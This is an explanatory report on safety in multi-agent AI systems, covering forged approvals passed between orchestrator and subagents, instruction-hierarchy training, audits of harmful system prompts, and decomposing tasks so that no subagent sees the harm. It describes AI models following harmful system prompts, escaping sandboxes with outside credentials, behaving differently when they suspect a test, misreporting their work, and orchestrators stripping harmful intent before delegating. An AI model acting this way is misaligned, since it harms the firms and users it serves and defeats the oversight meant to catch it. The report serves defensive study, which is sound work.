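Anthropic addresses delegation in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes the character and conduct it wants from the model. When Claude directs other agents, it relates to them as an operator or user relates to Claude. A Claude subagent should therefore trust an orchestrating Claude about as much as it would trust a person in that role, with no extra trust for being the same model. If an agent passes on an approval that it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved, and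 check it against other information when the stakes are high. Anthropic adds that the authority to approve can't expand as it passes down a chain of agents.

This fits the forged note better than a ranking of roles does, because it considers whether the claim is true as well as the speaker's rank. A Claude transfer subagent that read "the supplier's details have been confirmed" should ask who confirmed them, but to do so it has to recognise that the approval came second-hand. If the orchestrator writes the sentence into the system instructions without naming a source, it looks like the firm's own statement. Claude Code attaches a header to a subagent's report that denies authority to any approval inside it. This header protects the orchestrator, but not a subagent receiving the orchestrator's instructions.

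The same asymmetry affects warnings. In its new version, OpenAI asks the model to support human oversight and to flag any evidence that it has been compromised. A subagent can usually raise such a flag only in its report to the orchestrator, where it counts as information with no authority. The orchestrator may then leave it out of the summary that a person reads.

### Training a model to respect the ranking

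A model follows written rules only as far as training teaches it to. Guo and colleagues built a set of tasks to teach this and trained GPT-5-Mini on them, a model older and smaller than the GPT-5.6 models that can run hosted subagents. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of response more likely.

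Training a model to prioritize higher-ranking instructions is difficult because it can fail or succeed for the wrong reasons. It may break a high-ranking rule because the task was too hard, or keep the rule by refusing everything. A grader that is itself a language model can also be fooled. The researchers therefore used easy tasks and graded the responses with short programs. A typical rule requires the model to include the word "kiwi", use a certain format or keep a PIN secret.

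Each training example takes shape in three stages:

1. A language model drafts a task, with a rule in a high-ranking message, a blank space for a lower-ranking message and a program that checks whether a response obeys the rule. The researchers test the program on sample responses and review the task by hand.
2. During training, an attacking model with no safety guardrails fills in the blank. It tries a message on the model being trained, learns whether the rule held and revises the message, up to a fixed number of attempts.
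3. The model being trained responds several times to the finished conversation, and the program scores each response.

The attacking model stays the same throughout, but its attacks get harder because it practises on a model that keeps improving.

Some tasks contain no real conflict. They seem to request something forbidden, such as a password, but the high-ranking message permits it, so the model fails if it refuses. The researchers measured robustness as the share of conversations in which the model keeps the highest-ranking rule despite a conflicting lower-ranking instruction. When they left out the tasks without a real conflict, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and a measure of helpfulness on safety-related requests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

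The full training improved most results, with one exception that is important for nested systems:

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| System against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer against user | 83% | 95% |
| System against developer | 86% | 86% |
| Hidden instructions in tool results, OpenAI's own test | 44% | 100% |
| Hidden instructions, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |

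The conflicts between roles in the middle three rows came from conversations in which people had deliberately attacked earlier OpenAI models, so 86% isn't a success rate for everyday use. The flat result is still a concern, because a conflict between system and developer messages is a conflict between the provider and the outer layer, and training did not strengthen the provider's side on this test. The researchers' training tasks may have transferred less well to this kind of conflict, since training did help with the other two pairs of roles.

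The gains against hidden instructions are more encouraging for the reading subagent, because it receives the forged invoice as a tool result and the trained model has learnt to disregard orders in tool results. The transfer subagent does not benefit once the orchestrator has rewritten the note as part of the task.

Guo and colleagues also tested messages in which an attacker included a fake system message and claimed authority. Training made the model considerably better at resisting these, even though it included no attacks of this kind. This should help in enacted nesting, where the made-up system prompt is written as if it had a higher rank than its label supports. Real nesting has the opposite problem, because the outer layer attaches a genuine label to text that doesn't deserve it.

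Persistent attackers still got through. The researchers recruited 127 people to attack the models and offered bounties, usually $510 split among everyone who beat a given combination of model and task type. The testers succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task on the trained model (an average of 52, up from 33). Only about 0.4% of individual attempts on the trained model worked. A person may give up after 50 attempts, but a program that rewrites and resends a request can easily continue. The researchers also trained another model to attack the finished one, and the attacker's success rate rose throughout its training.

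Deployers sometimes try to reinforce the ranking by repeating the important rule after the lower-ranking text or by explaining the ranking in the system prompt. Repeating the rule made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. After training, the measures that Guo and colleagues tried added little robustness and reduced ability more, and some reduced both. A deployer who adds such reminders to every subagent's instructions should therefore retest them whenever the model changes. The training itself lowered the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 in ordinary chat from 71% to 66%, although its science and mathematics scores held steady.

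### Which way the protection runs

Safety depends heavily on what the higher-level instructions contain. When Guo and colleagues put a safety policy in the system message, the trained model produced unsafe responses 0.7% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the original model. They suggest that unsafe user requests conflict with the policy, so a model that is better at resolving conflicts is also better at refusing them. If an outer layer leaves the policy out of a subagent's instructions, the subagent has no such conflict to resolve.

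The training is also based on the assumption that the higher level is right. Every attack in IH-Challenge is in a lower-ranking message, and the grading program checks only whether the response obeyed the higher-ranking one. The researchers had a good reason for this design, which lets them write the program before they know what the attack will be. But the model never earns a reward for noticing that a high-ranking instruction is itself the attack. The formula has the same bias, because the highest level narrows the options first and nothing from a lower level can restore a response that it ruled out.

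Suppose the accounts assistant's orchestrator copies the forged note into the transfer subagent's developer message and puts the employee's original request below it as a user message. The employee had asked the assistant to phone the supplier if anything looked new, but the developer message calls for payment without a phone check. A model that follows the ranking should discard the employee's request, and better training on the ranking would make it do so more reliably.

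The transfer subagent still has some defences in the root rules and its training to refuse harmful requests, and it may treat an instruction as a possible mistake. It takes separate experiments to measure how well those defences hold against openly harmful system instructions. The forged payment is a harder case because "pay this supplier without calling" looks like a routine decision that a firm is entitled to make.

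A tester could separate the two problems by giving the transfer subagent the same note in three places: a quoted tool result, a user message below the firm's rule, and a developer message that replaces the rule. If the subagent ignores the note in the first two cases and obeys it in the third, it is following the ranking as OpenAI designed it. The firm would then need to change what the orchestrator is allowed to write in the developer message, because further training on the ranking would not make the payment less likely to go through.

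## What inner models do when the outer instructions are harmful

Any busy firm might tell its accounts assistant to pay a supplier without a telephone check, so that instruction alone is not clear evidence of harm. If the orchestrator instead told the transfer subagent to help steal the firm's money, the subagent would have plain evidence of harm in its own call, and its training to refuse would have the best chance of working. How often that training works varies with the model and with the part of the request that carries the harmful instruction.

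### What no system message can unlock

In one of OpenAI's examples, a system message announces a testing mode in which no safety policy applies, and the user then asks for sexual content about a minor. OpenAI says the model should refuse because a root rule forbids such content. OpenAI accepts that models without such limits are useful for safety testing, but it doesn't want a message to turn a publicly deployed model into one. The model should also refuse if the instruction comes from an orchestrator, whose text ranks below OpenAI's system messages.

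Root rules also cover less dramatic harms. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer authorises a library's assistant to reproduce any book in full. The model should still decline and offer a summary instead, because a root rule protects authors' rights.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, lower-ranking text should not be able to talk the model out of a root rule, whether through bare commands, moral appeals such as a claim that people will die, or clever readings of the Spec itself. An orchestrator could produce all of these at length and vary them from call to call.

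OpenAI describes root rules as mostly bans on contributing to catastrophic risks, causing direct physical harm, breaking the law or undermining the chain of command. Within those rules, deployers can change much of the model's behaviour. A developer can stop a maths tutor from giving answers or have a shop's assistant steer customers away from competitors. A user can ask for a roast, and OpenAI wants the model to prioritise that request over its lower-ranking policy against abuse. In a nested system, the orchestrator can request a roast on behalf of a person who didn't want one.

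OpenAI also makes some promises only for its own products. People who use ChatGPT should have access to trustworthy safety-critical information and be able to learn the important rules behind the model's behaviour. OpenAI encourages developers to follow the same principles but doesn't require them to. The employee who uses the accounts assistant therefore has no such promise about the instructions given to its subagents.

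OpenAI bars its models from enforcing law or morality, including by whistleblowing, so the transfer subagent should refuse to help with the theft but should not email the firm's director about it. If the order originated with the orchestrator, the refusal may reach only the orchestrator, which could then try again.

### The gap in Claude Opus 4's training

The clearest public case of a model following harmful system instructions comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Opus 4. *System Card* (2025), the model's safety report, describes early versions that often complied when a system prompt called for harmful behaviour. When told to act as a shopping assistant for illegal markets, they placed orders for fentanyl and stolen identity information, and tried extensively to find weapons-grade nuclear material. According to Fortune (2025), early versions would also help plan terrorist attacks.

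While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had left out the only training dataset that contained harmful system prompts. Fortune reported that restoring the dataset largely mitigated the problem, but Anthropic didn't think the omission was the sole cause, and it needed several kinds of changes to the model's training to address the problem.

Anthropic presumably had plenty of other training data in which the model refused users' harmful requests. If so, refusals learnt from user messages did not carry over well to the same requests in the system prompt. The early versions were unfinished, so weaker safety training in general may explain part of the result. But the missing dataset is a good reason for deployers to test harmful instructions in every field that an orchestrator can write, because a model that refuses a request in a user message may accept it as a standing instruction.

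The episode also supports testing before release. Anthropic found the fault in versions the public never used, and could correct it. A deployer who fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular job) could create a similar fault and might have no comparable test to reveal it.

### Results from 2026

Anthropic has continued to test how susceptible its models are to harmful system prompts, and they have not improved steadily. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, including resistance to misuse, but slightly worse at resisting harmful system prompts and "prefill", in which the caller writes the beginning of the model's reply. On tests of malicious programming requests, Sonnet 5 refused much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6. It therefore improved on one part of the request and got slightly worse on two others, which fits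 the lesson of Opus 4.

Sonnet 5 matters to nested systems because Sonnet models are cheaper than Anthropic's largest models, and Anthropic used an earlier Sonnet for the subagents in its research system. Anthropic says Sonnet 5 is less aligned than its recent Opus and Mythos models. A deployer who uses it for subagents to save money may therefore get weaker refusals in the model calls that take actions.

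A month later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model it had tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5's successor, Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, describes tests of the model as an agent that writes code and operates a computer. However, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in those tests. It also helped most often with harmless security work and with "dual-use" tasks, which could serve attackers or defenders.

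This looks at least partly like a trade-off, because much legitimate security work resembles an attack, and a model that refuses less of it will probably comply with more malicious requests too. Anthropic ran the tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production, so they measured only the trained model's behavior. The result is the right one for judging whether the subagent itself would refuse, but it is a poor guide to how often an attack on Anthropic's service would succeed.

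The two findings about Opus are hard to combine because Opus 5's came from an audit covering many kinds of simulated misuse, while Opus 5.5's came from agent tasks, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also from September, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 on the audit but slightly worse than Opus 5.

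Comparisons like these give the direction of change and leave open how many harmful instructions in a hundred a model would follow. Anthropic has published exact rates for a related problem, in which nobody asks for harm but the task is hard to finish without it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running programs. Most of the scenarios could only be solved by escaping it. The shares in which each model used credentials or files from outside were:

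| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

This is a large improvement within one year. It should also hold when orchestrators assign impossible tasks, though 3.1% of 1,800 scenarios is still about 56 escapes.

Small rates also grow when an outer layer can retry. If every attempt had an independent 0.7% chance of succeeding, the rate of unsafe responses that Guo and colleagues measured after training, 100 attempts would produce at least one unsafe response about half the time:

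1 − (1 − 0.007)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50

In practice, repeated attempts aren't independent. A model may refuse some requests every time and others only sometimes, so repetition mostly works on the latter. Still, the inner model doesn't remember its earlier refusals, so the deployer's code is the natural place to count them and stop the task after one or two.

Some of a provider's safety fixes do not reach inner models in other companies' applications. In June 2026, Anthropic acknowledged several safety weaknesses in Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and said it had largely addressed them by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat application. It was still working on a training-based fix for later models. An application that calls Fable 5 directly supplies its own system prompt, so its subagents would still have the weaknesses unless the deployer added similar instructions.

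### One model auditing another

Anthropic's audit scores themselves come from a nested system. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the method used for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, describes an "investigator" model that acts as the outer layer and a target model that it calls. *Automated Behavioral Audit* gives the investigator wide control over what the target reads. A session goes roughly as follows:

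1. A person writes a short description of a scenario worth testing.
2. The investigator turns it into system instructions for the target and a first message from an imaginary user.
3. The target replies. If it tries to use a tool, the investigator makes up the result, so the target can try to buy something illegal without any order being placed.
4. The investigator continues as the user. It can also rewind the conversation to try a different approach, start again, or write part of the target's reply.
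5. A separate judge model reads the session and scores the target's behaviour.

Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions on each model, about two for each of roughly 1,150 handwritten scenarios. The judge scored roughly 30 kinds of behaviour, covering safety, honesty, character and possible obstacles to the evaluation. Other researchers can run the same kind of audit with Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. Anthropic used Petri for external comparisons when it assessed Claude Opus 4.5.

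The method is useful to deployers because the investigator controls the same things as a real orchestrator. It writes the system instructions and can present a harmful order as company policy or as part of a role. Unlike a fixed list of test questions, it can also adapt when the target refuses. The method would suit the accounts assistant well, since an investigator could give the transfer subagent dozens of openly fraudulent orders while a simulated bank accepted the payments.

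An investigator model with strong safety training may write weak attacks or refuse to write any, which would make the target look safer than it is. Guo and colleagues avoided this by using an attacking model without safety guardrails.

In 2025, Anthropic audited OpenAI's models using what it called a "fairly arbitrary" set of 250 starting prompts. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse on many measures, including cooperation with misuse. Anthropic warned that the scores depended heavily on which behaviours the prompts elicited. A different set of prompts could have changed the size of the gap, and perhaps the order of the models.

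Anthropic averaged the scores over all the conversations, and an average can hide the difference between common minor lapses and rare serious ones. Suppose a judge uses a scale from 1 (no problem) to 10 (severe). A model that behaves perfectly in 90% of sessions and terribly in 10% scores

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

A model that gets a 2 in 90% of sessions and a 1 in the rest also averages 1.9, but a firm would much rather have this model making its payments than the first. If a tenth of the sessions involve harmful system instructions, a change in the model's average score in those sessions moves the overall average by only a tenth as much.

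Even a clean result has limits. If a target refused in all of 100 sessions with harmful system instructions, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, because a model that fails 3% of the time has roughly a 5% chance of getting through 100 sessions without a failure:

(1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The sessions aren't a random sample of real use, though that calculation treats them as one. An investigator searching for weaknesses should find more failures per session than occur in ordinary use. It may also miss a kind of attack that the scenarios don't describe.

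The judge is another source of error. In the audit of OpenAI's models, Anthropic used a judge based on Claude. When the investigator, target and judge come from one company, they may share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. A judge can also give a wrong verdict with high confidence, as Wahi's did. People should read a sample of the transcripts, including some that the judge scored as harmless.

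### Targets that suspect a test

A model may behave better because it detects signs of a test. To check this in Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers identified patterns in the model's internal activity associated with the suspicion of a test, suppressed them and ran the audit again. This modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse, but results on other evaluations changed little (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026; see also thezvi's commentary, *Claude Opus 4.6*).

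Harmful system prompts were among the few areas where suspicion made a difference, so the ordinary audit probably understates how often Opus 4.6 would follow a harmful outer layer in real use. The experiment doesn't show by how much, because suppressing internal activity may disturb more than the suspicion, and some of the extra compliance could come from that.

The problem appears to be growing. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. It also draws on other evidence, such as monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testers. The low escape rate of Mythos 5.2 in the weakened sandbox should be interpreted with the same caution, since a model might recognise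 a sandbox with an obvious hole as a test.

Testers can easily count a model's suspicion that it is being tested only when the model states it, and a model could have the same suspicion without writing it down. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic lists as a limitation of its analysis that awareness of evaluations may be more common than it believes.

Nesting could also cause the opposite mistake, in which a subagent takes a real task for a test. Real subagents often receive terse tasks from another model, with little background and no sign of a person, and audits look much the same to them. A subagent that mistakes a real payment for a simulated one might be extra careful, or it might decide that the payment has no consequences. OpenAI's rule that models should treat side effects as real is meant to prevent the second outcome.

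A deployer can reduce the problem by building tests from real calls. The firm could take a week of real instructions to the transfer subagent, replace one with an openly fraudulent order, and connect the subagent to a copy of the payment page that moves no money. The test would then match ordinary work in style, length and clutter, which made-up scenarios rarely do.

### The change to Grok's system prompt

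The audits mainly test for behaviour that a model should refuse. A harmful system prompt can also instruct a model to do something that isn't prohibited, as happened to xAI in May 2025. The company's chatbot, Grok, answers people who mention it on the social network X. On May 14, it began replying to unrelated posts with claims about the killing of white people in South Africa.

xAI explained the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of the response bot at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its internal policies and core values. Whoever made it had got around the company's existing review process for prompt changes.

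Little in the instruction would have triggered Grok's trained refusals, since models discuss disputed political claims all the time and a developer is normally entitled to tell a chatbot which subjects to raise. The harm came from pushing one claim on many people who had asked about something else. Nothing in the system prompt showed that the person who wrote it lacked permission. The problem was easier to see in a few dozen replies read together than in any single reply, and users on X could read them that way.

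xAI announced three measures. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. It would also set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to incidents that automated systems missed.

The review requirement addresses the cause most directly, and any firm with a fixed system prompt could copy it. The accounts assistant's rule about telephoning suppliers deserves at least as much protection as the code that makes the payments. Publication is weaker, because outsiders can check only the text that the company chooses to post and cannot confirm that the running system uses it. Neither measure would do much when an orchestrator writes new instructions for each call. Of the three measures, only the monitoring team might catch harmful instructions of that kind, and only after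 some of the answers have gone out.

Reviewing only the prompt also leaves the surrounding code unchecked. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages for about 16 hours. xAI attributed this to an update in code upstream of the bot, separate from the underlying language model. Code that prepares a model's input can change the model's behaviour as much as a prompt edit can, so that code needs the same review.

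### Open-weight inner models

xAI could correct Grok for everyone because it ran the service. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone can download a copy and run it on their own computers. In that case, no provider stands between the outer layer and the model. There are no provider's instructions and no provider's filters unless the person running the model adds them.

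Whoever runs a downloaded model can fill in every role, so the ranking of instructions also loses its top levels. The root rules remain only as behaviour the model learnt in training. Whoever runs the model can also write the start of its reply on every call. Sonnet 5 became slightly more susceptible to this attack.

The owner of the computer can change those habits too, by training the model further until it stops refusing. A deployer can do this once and then give the orchestrator the altered model. A deployer may also do it by accident, if training a model on thousands of ordinary payments makes it more compliant in general.

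Anthropic makes "helpful-only" versions of its models, with reduced safety training, to find out what they can do. The fully trained Opus 5 refused to help run a simulated covert influence campaign. The helpful-only version took part but was well short of being able to run one by itself. Two months later, the helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 was more capable than Opus 5 at the same kind of task. When a model doesn't refuse, lack of ability is the remaining barrier, and it gets lower with each generation. Claude's weights are not public, but there is little reason to expect open-weight models to differ on this point.

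Safeguards outside the model can matter as much as its training. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone because it has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but requires organisations to apply for access to Mythos. Anyone can download an open-weight model without applying, and it comes without these external safeguards.

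Open-weight models are also harder to correct. If the fault in early versions of Opus 4 had turned up in one after release, the developer could have published a better version, but nobody could have forced people to install it. Someone who wanted a compliant inner model would have had a reason to keep the old one.

Open weights also have advantages for a careful deployer. The model doesn't change without warning, so earlier test results still apply. The deployer can also examine the model's internal activity and repeat the kind of experiment that Anthropic ran on Opus 4.6, which outsiders can't do with a model available only through a provider's service. Many deployers rent open-weight models from a hosting company, which can run its own filters, as a provider would. It's worth asking whether it does before signing a contract.

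In a design like AOrchestra, the orchestrator chooses a model for each subagent. One model's refusal can come back as an ordinary failure, and the orchestrator may then assign the task to a different model. If the available models include an open-weight model with weak refusals, a prohibited task may reach that model without anyone planning it. The deployer can prevent this in ordinary code by fixing which models may handle payments and by sending any refusal to a person before another model receives the task.

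## What an inner model cannot see when a task is divided

A subagent can refuse an openly fraudulent order because the order contains the evidence of fraud. But an orchestrator that divides a payment into small steps may never write such an order. It tells the transfer subagent to open the bank's website, enter a name and account number, type an amount and press Confirm. Each step is harmless by itself, and a well-trained model should carry it out. But if the invoice for the payment is forged, the steps together send the firm's money to a thief.

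The harm comes from the task as a whole, but the transfer subagent receives only part of that task. People can also divide a harmful task on purpose, so that no single request reveals the task's aim.

### What the missing context is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives a sense of how much the subagent is missing. In terms of odds, it is

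P(fraud | E) ÷ P(genuine | E) = [P(E | fraud) ÷ P(E | genuine)] × [P(fraud) ÷ P(genuine)]

where E is the evidence in the call. The bracket with E in it is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often that evidence accompanies a fraud than a genuine payment.

Suppose there are 1,000 genuine payments for each fraudulent one, and every payment ends with the instruction "press Confirm". The likelihood ratio is 1 because the instruction is equally likely in both cases, so seeing it leaves the odds of fraud at 1 to 1,000. A subagent that refused the instruction would block 1,000 genuine payments for each theft it prevented. A more capable model would do no better, since the text is identical in both cases.

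Suppose the call also includes the fact that the firm has never paid this account before. Every forged invoice has a new account number, and so does 1 genuine payment in 100, because suppliers sometimes change banks. The likelihood ratio is therefore 100, and the odds of forgery rise to 1 to 10.

The employee's original request can provide more evidence. When a supplier really changes banks, the employee usually knows and mentions it, say 19 times out of 20. An employee fooled by a forgery has nothing to mention. A request with no mention of the new account is therefore 20 times as likely in a fraud as in a real change, which brings the odds to 2 to 1.

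| Evidence in the call | Genuine payments that fit, for each fraud | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| "Press Confirm" | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| The account is also new | 10 | 9% |
| The original request also mentions no change of bank | 0.5 | 67% |

These figures are invented, and a careful forger could weaken the last step by writing to the employee about the new account beforehand. But two short facts were enough to change the assessment of the payment from routine to probably fraudulent. Even at a 9% chance of fraud, a phone call is clearly worthwhile, because the firm would make about eleven calls for each fraud it stopped.

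### An experiment with computer-use agents

In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (April 2026), Ding, Zhai and colleagues tested agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. They wrote 300 tasks by hand, covering eight applications and 12 kinds of harm. In every task, the user's instruction is innocent, and the danger comes from the surroundings, such as a phishing website, or from the result, such as sending a stranger a document that contains passwords.

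The researchers tested six open-weight models and two Claude models working alone. They also tested three systems in which an orchestrator divides the task and an "operator" model works the screen, and they concentrated on one called CoAct-1. Each agent attempted each task three times, and the researchers counted a failure if the agent caused the harm in any run.

| System | Tasks that ended in harm |
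|---|---|
| Open-weight models alone | Over 90% for each |
| Claude Opus 4.5 alone | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 73.0% |
| CoAct-1 with GPT-5 as orchestrator and Sonnet 4.5 as operator | 92.7% |
| CoAct-1 with Sonnet 4.5 in both roles | About 91% |

Sonnet was less safe inside CoAct-1 than alone, even when it filled both roles. Part of the reason may be that CoAct-1 had up to 25 steps per task and Sonnet alone had 15, so CoAct-1 had more time to reach a harmful result. The extra steps don't explain the drop in refusals, though. Sonnet alone refused every time on about a quarter of the tasks, but when it filled both roles in CoAct-1, it did so on fewer than 1%.

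When the Claude models refused, they almost always did so at the first step. An operator in CoAct-1 starts afresh with each subtask, so it should have more chances to refuse, but it rarely did. Ding and colleagues think the subtasks hide the user's goal, which the operator needs to know to recognise the danger on the screen. In one example, Sonnet received an innocent request to deal with an email, recognised the email as phishing and refused. When an orchestrator broke the same job into steps, Sonnet followed them and ran a malicious program.

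To test the explanation, the researchers took 43 tasks that Sonnet had consistently refused alone but never refused as CoAct-1's operator. They then gave Sonnet, working alone, three versions of each task:

- With the user's original instruction, 27.9% of the tasks ended in harm.
- With all the orchestrator's subtasks joined together, 79.1% did.
- With an instruction that Sonnet had reconstructed from those subtasks and the opening screen, 86.1% did.

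Sonnet did not recover what the original instruction had told it, even though the joined subtasks were complete and in order. This is a problem for any monitor that relies on reading a whole sequence of calls. The gap is probably inflated, because the researchers chose the tasks on which the two arrangements had differed most. Sonnet had refused all 43 of these tasks earlier, but 12 went wrong when it tried them again with the same instruction.

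In another test, Ding and colleagues varied how finely the orchestrator divided the work by changing how many steps each subtask could contain, while keeping the total at 20 operator steps. They used 80 tasks that had gone wrong at least once in CoAct-1, with GPT-5 as orchestrator and Sonnet 4.5 as operator.

| Maximum steps per subtask | Orchestrator's turns | Tasks the orchestrator blocked | Tasks the operator refused |
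|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 15 | 2 |

The orchestrator blocked three times as many tasks when it had to delegate the whole job at once. Ding and colleagues say this is because a large subtask makes the orchestrator write out a complete plan, such as logging in to a bank and transferring funds, which exposes the risk. A small subtask might only be to type a username. With the largest subtasks, the orchestrator sometimes rewrote the job safely, for example by telling the operator to report a phishing email instead of obeying it.

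The sample is small and covers one system with one pair of models, both from 2025. Almost all the improvement came at the last setting, and even there the orchestrator failed to block 65 of the 80 tasks. All the tasks had already caused trouble, so the counts are weak evidence about ordinary work. Still, the improvement fits the explanation, and the operator's refusals hardly changed. This suggests that the orchestrator is the more promising place for a safety check when it has the original request.

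An orchestrator can also recognise that a request is harmful and pass on the work anyway. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 49 openly harmful tasks, first alone and then as an orchestrator with a subagent that saw only the orchestrator's instruction. As orchestrator, GPT-5 kept the harmful purpose in its instructions for one task and removed it from the instructions for 34. Its subagent still carried out its instruction in full in 18 tasks, compared with 11 when GPT-5 worked alone.

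Ying and colleagues conclude that the rewriting removed the sign of harm but left much of the harmful work in place. This may overstate the problem, because they count every instruction the subagent completed, and some rewritten instructions could have been safe. They also pressured the orchestrators to finish, which may have encouraged delegation. Results varied greatly between models. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 15 completed tasks alone to 38 with delegation, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 10 to 2, mainly because it refused most tasks before delegating anything. Dividing a task doesn't have to weaken a system's refusals if the model that reads the original request is strict enough.

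### What a summary leaves out

The orchestrator also has a limited view of its subagents' work, since it usually receives only their reports. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a personal assistant, presents this as a way to keep the orchestrator's context short, but it also means that what the orchestrator knows may depend on a single report.

*Governance at the Boundary* (Li and Wang, 2026) measured how many important facts were lost in handoffs between components. Its agents performed customer checks for a simulated bank, either as a single agent, as a fixed series of stages or as an orchestrator with subagents. The study tracked facts that had to pass through two handoffs between the component that discovered them and the one that acted. With Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small open-weight model, the fixed series lost 9 of 16 such facts and the orchestrator's system lost 22 of 26. With the stronger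 GPT-4.1 mini, the fixed series lost 1 of 30 and the orchestrator's system lost 1 of 18. The single agent lost none because it had no handoffs.

When a summary dropped a warning sign, the bank failed to investigate a risky customer, and when it dropped a fact that cleared someone, such as a date of birth that didn't match a person on a watch list, the bank investigated an innocent one. Across all the tasks, the orchestrator's system found relevant facts more often than the single agent did (in 27 of 100 Qwen runs, against 16), but then lost most of them. These are small counts from weak agents, which handled only 8 of 596 cases correctly from start to finish. Li and Wang acknowledge that they haven't shown the same effect in the strongest models.

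Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, found a similar effect in Claude Code, with Claude Opus 5 as the orchestrator. They put forged records among genuine ones and asked 180 questions about them. In one version of the test, Opus 5 accepted the forgers' answer once when it read the files itself, but 75 times when it relied on summaries by the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. The forgeries carried visible signs that something was wrong, but Haiku's summaries mentioned the main sign in only 96 cases. Opus 5 still accepted the false answer in 21 of those 96.

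When the subagent was another copy of Opus 5, the system made no errors, which suggests that the errors came from the weaker subagent rather than from delegation itself. This is a strong reason not to save money by using a weaker model to read the evidence. However, when the researchers removed the signs of forgery, Opus 5 accepted the false record 175 times out of 180 on its own and 173 times with a subagent. The accounts assistant's forged invoice resembles this harder case, because only the account number is wrong. A better summary of the invoice would not expose the forgery unless someone also compared the number with the supplier's past payments.

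A subagent may also misreport its own work. According to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), false claims are common in programming agents' reports, often alongside edits and checks the agents really made. A completed task is therefore poor evidence that the report is accurate. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) adds that a true account and one written to avoid further questions can use the same words, so the supervisor has to look at the surrounding evidence. If the transfer subagent reports that it checked the supplier's details, the firm needs to know what the subagent compared them with.

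Orchestrators can also be too quick to reject a subagent's answer. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of web research, describes one that rejected a subagent's correct publication date for a novel because the orchestrator recalled the wrong date. In another case, a subagent did not report that it had failed to retrieve a page, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that ran into the same obstacle.

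### Trusting a subagent for its name

An orchestrator with so little evidence may judge whether to trust a subagent by its name. In September 2026, Mao, Qian and colleagues tested this in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* with 1,890 tasks built from 30 scenarios, such as a web page with hidden instructions or an add-on that secretly deletes files. In each task, an orchestrator could choose among four subagents. One had a private goal that made it risky, and the other three worked for the user. The orchestrator could not change files itself, so every change went through a subagent it had authorised.

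The orchestrator saw a short description of each subagent. Depending on the task, this gave the model's name, its tier (top-range or cheaper) or whether it came from the same family as the orchestrator. Some descriptions were true, some were false and some hid the model's identity. The researchers tested eight orchestrator models in three agent programs (OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi), using 16 combinations, and obtained 27,826 valid runs.

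When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still took the risky one's advice or let it act in an average of 72.0% of cases across the 16 systems, with a range of 48% to 100%. These percentages cover a small part of the experiment, since Mao and colleagues count only 760 runs in which a subagent kept its authority after a contradiction. In most runs where the orchestrator could consult as few subagents as it liked, it received no contradicting evidence.

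The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's answer in 25.9% of tasks when the family names were true and 74.6% when they were reversed. The effect on actions was smaller: the risky answer determined what the system did in 18.1% of tasks with true names and 25.3% with reversed names. In some of the examples the researchers describe, the models behind the names also changed, so the names may not explain the whole difference.

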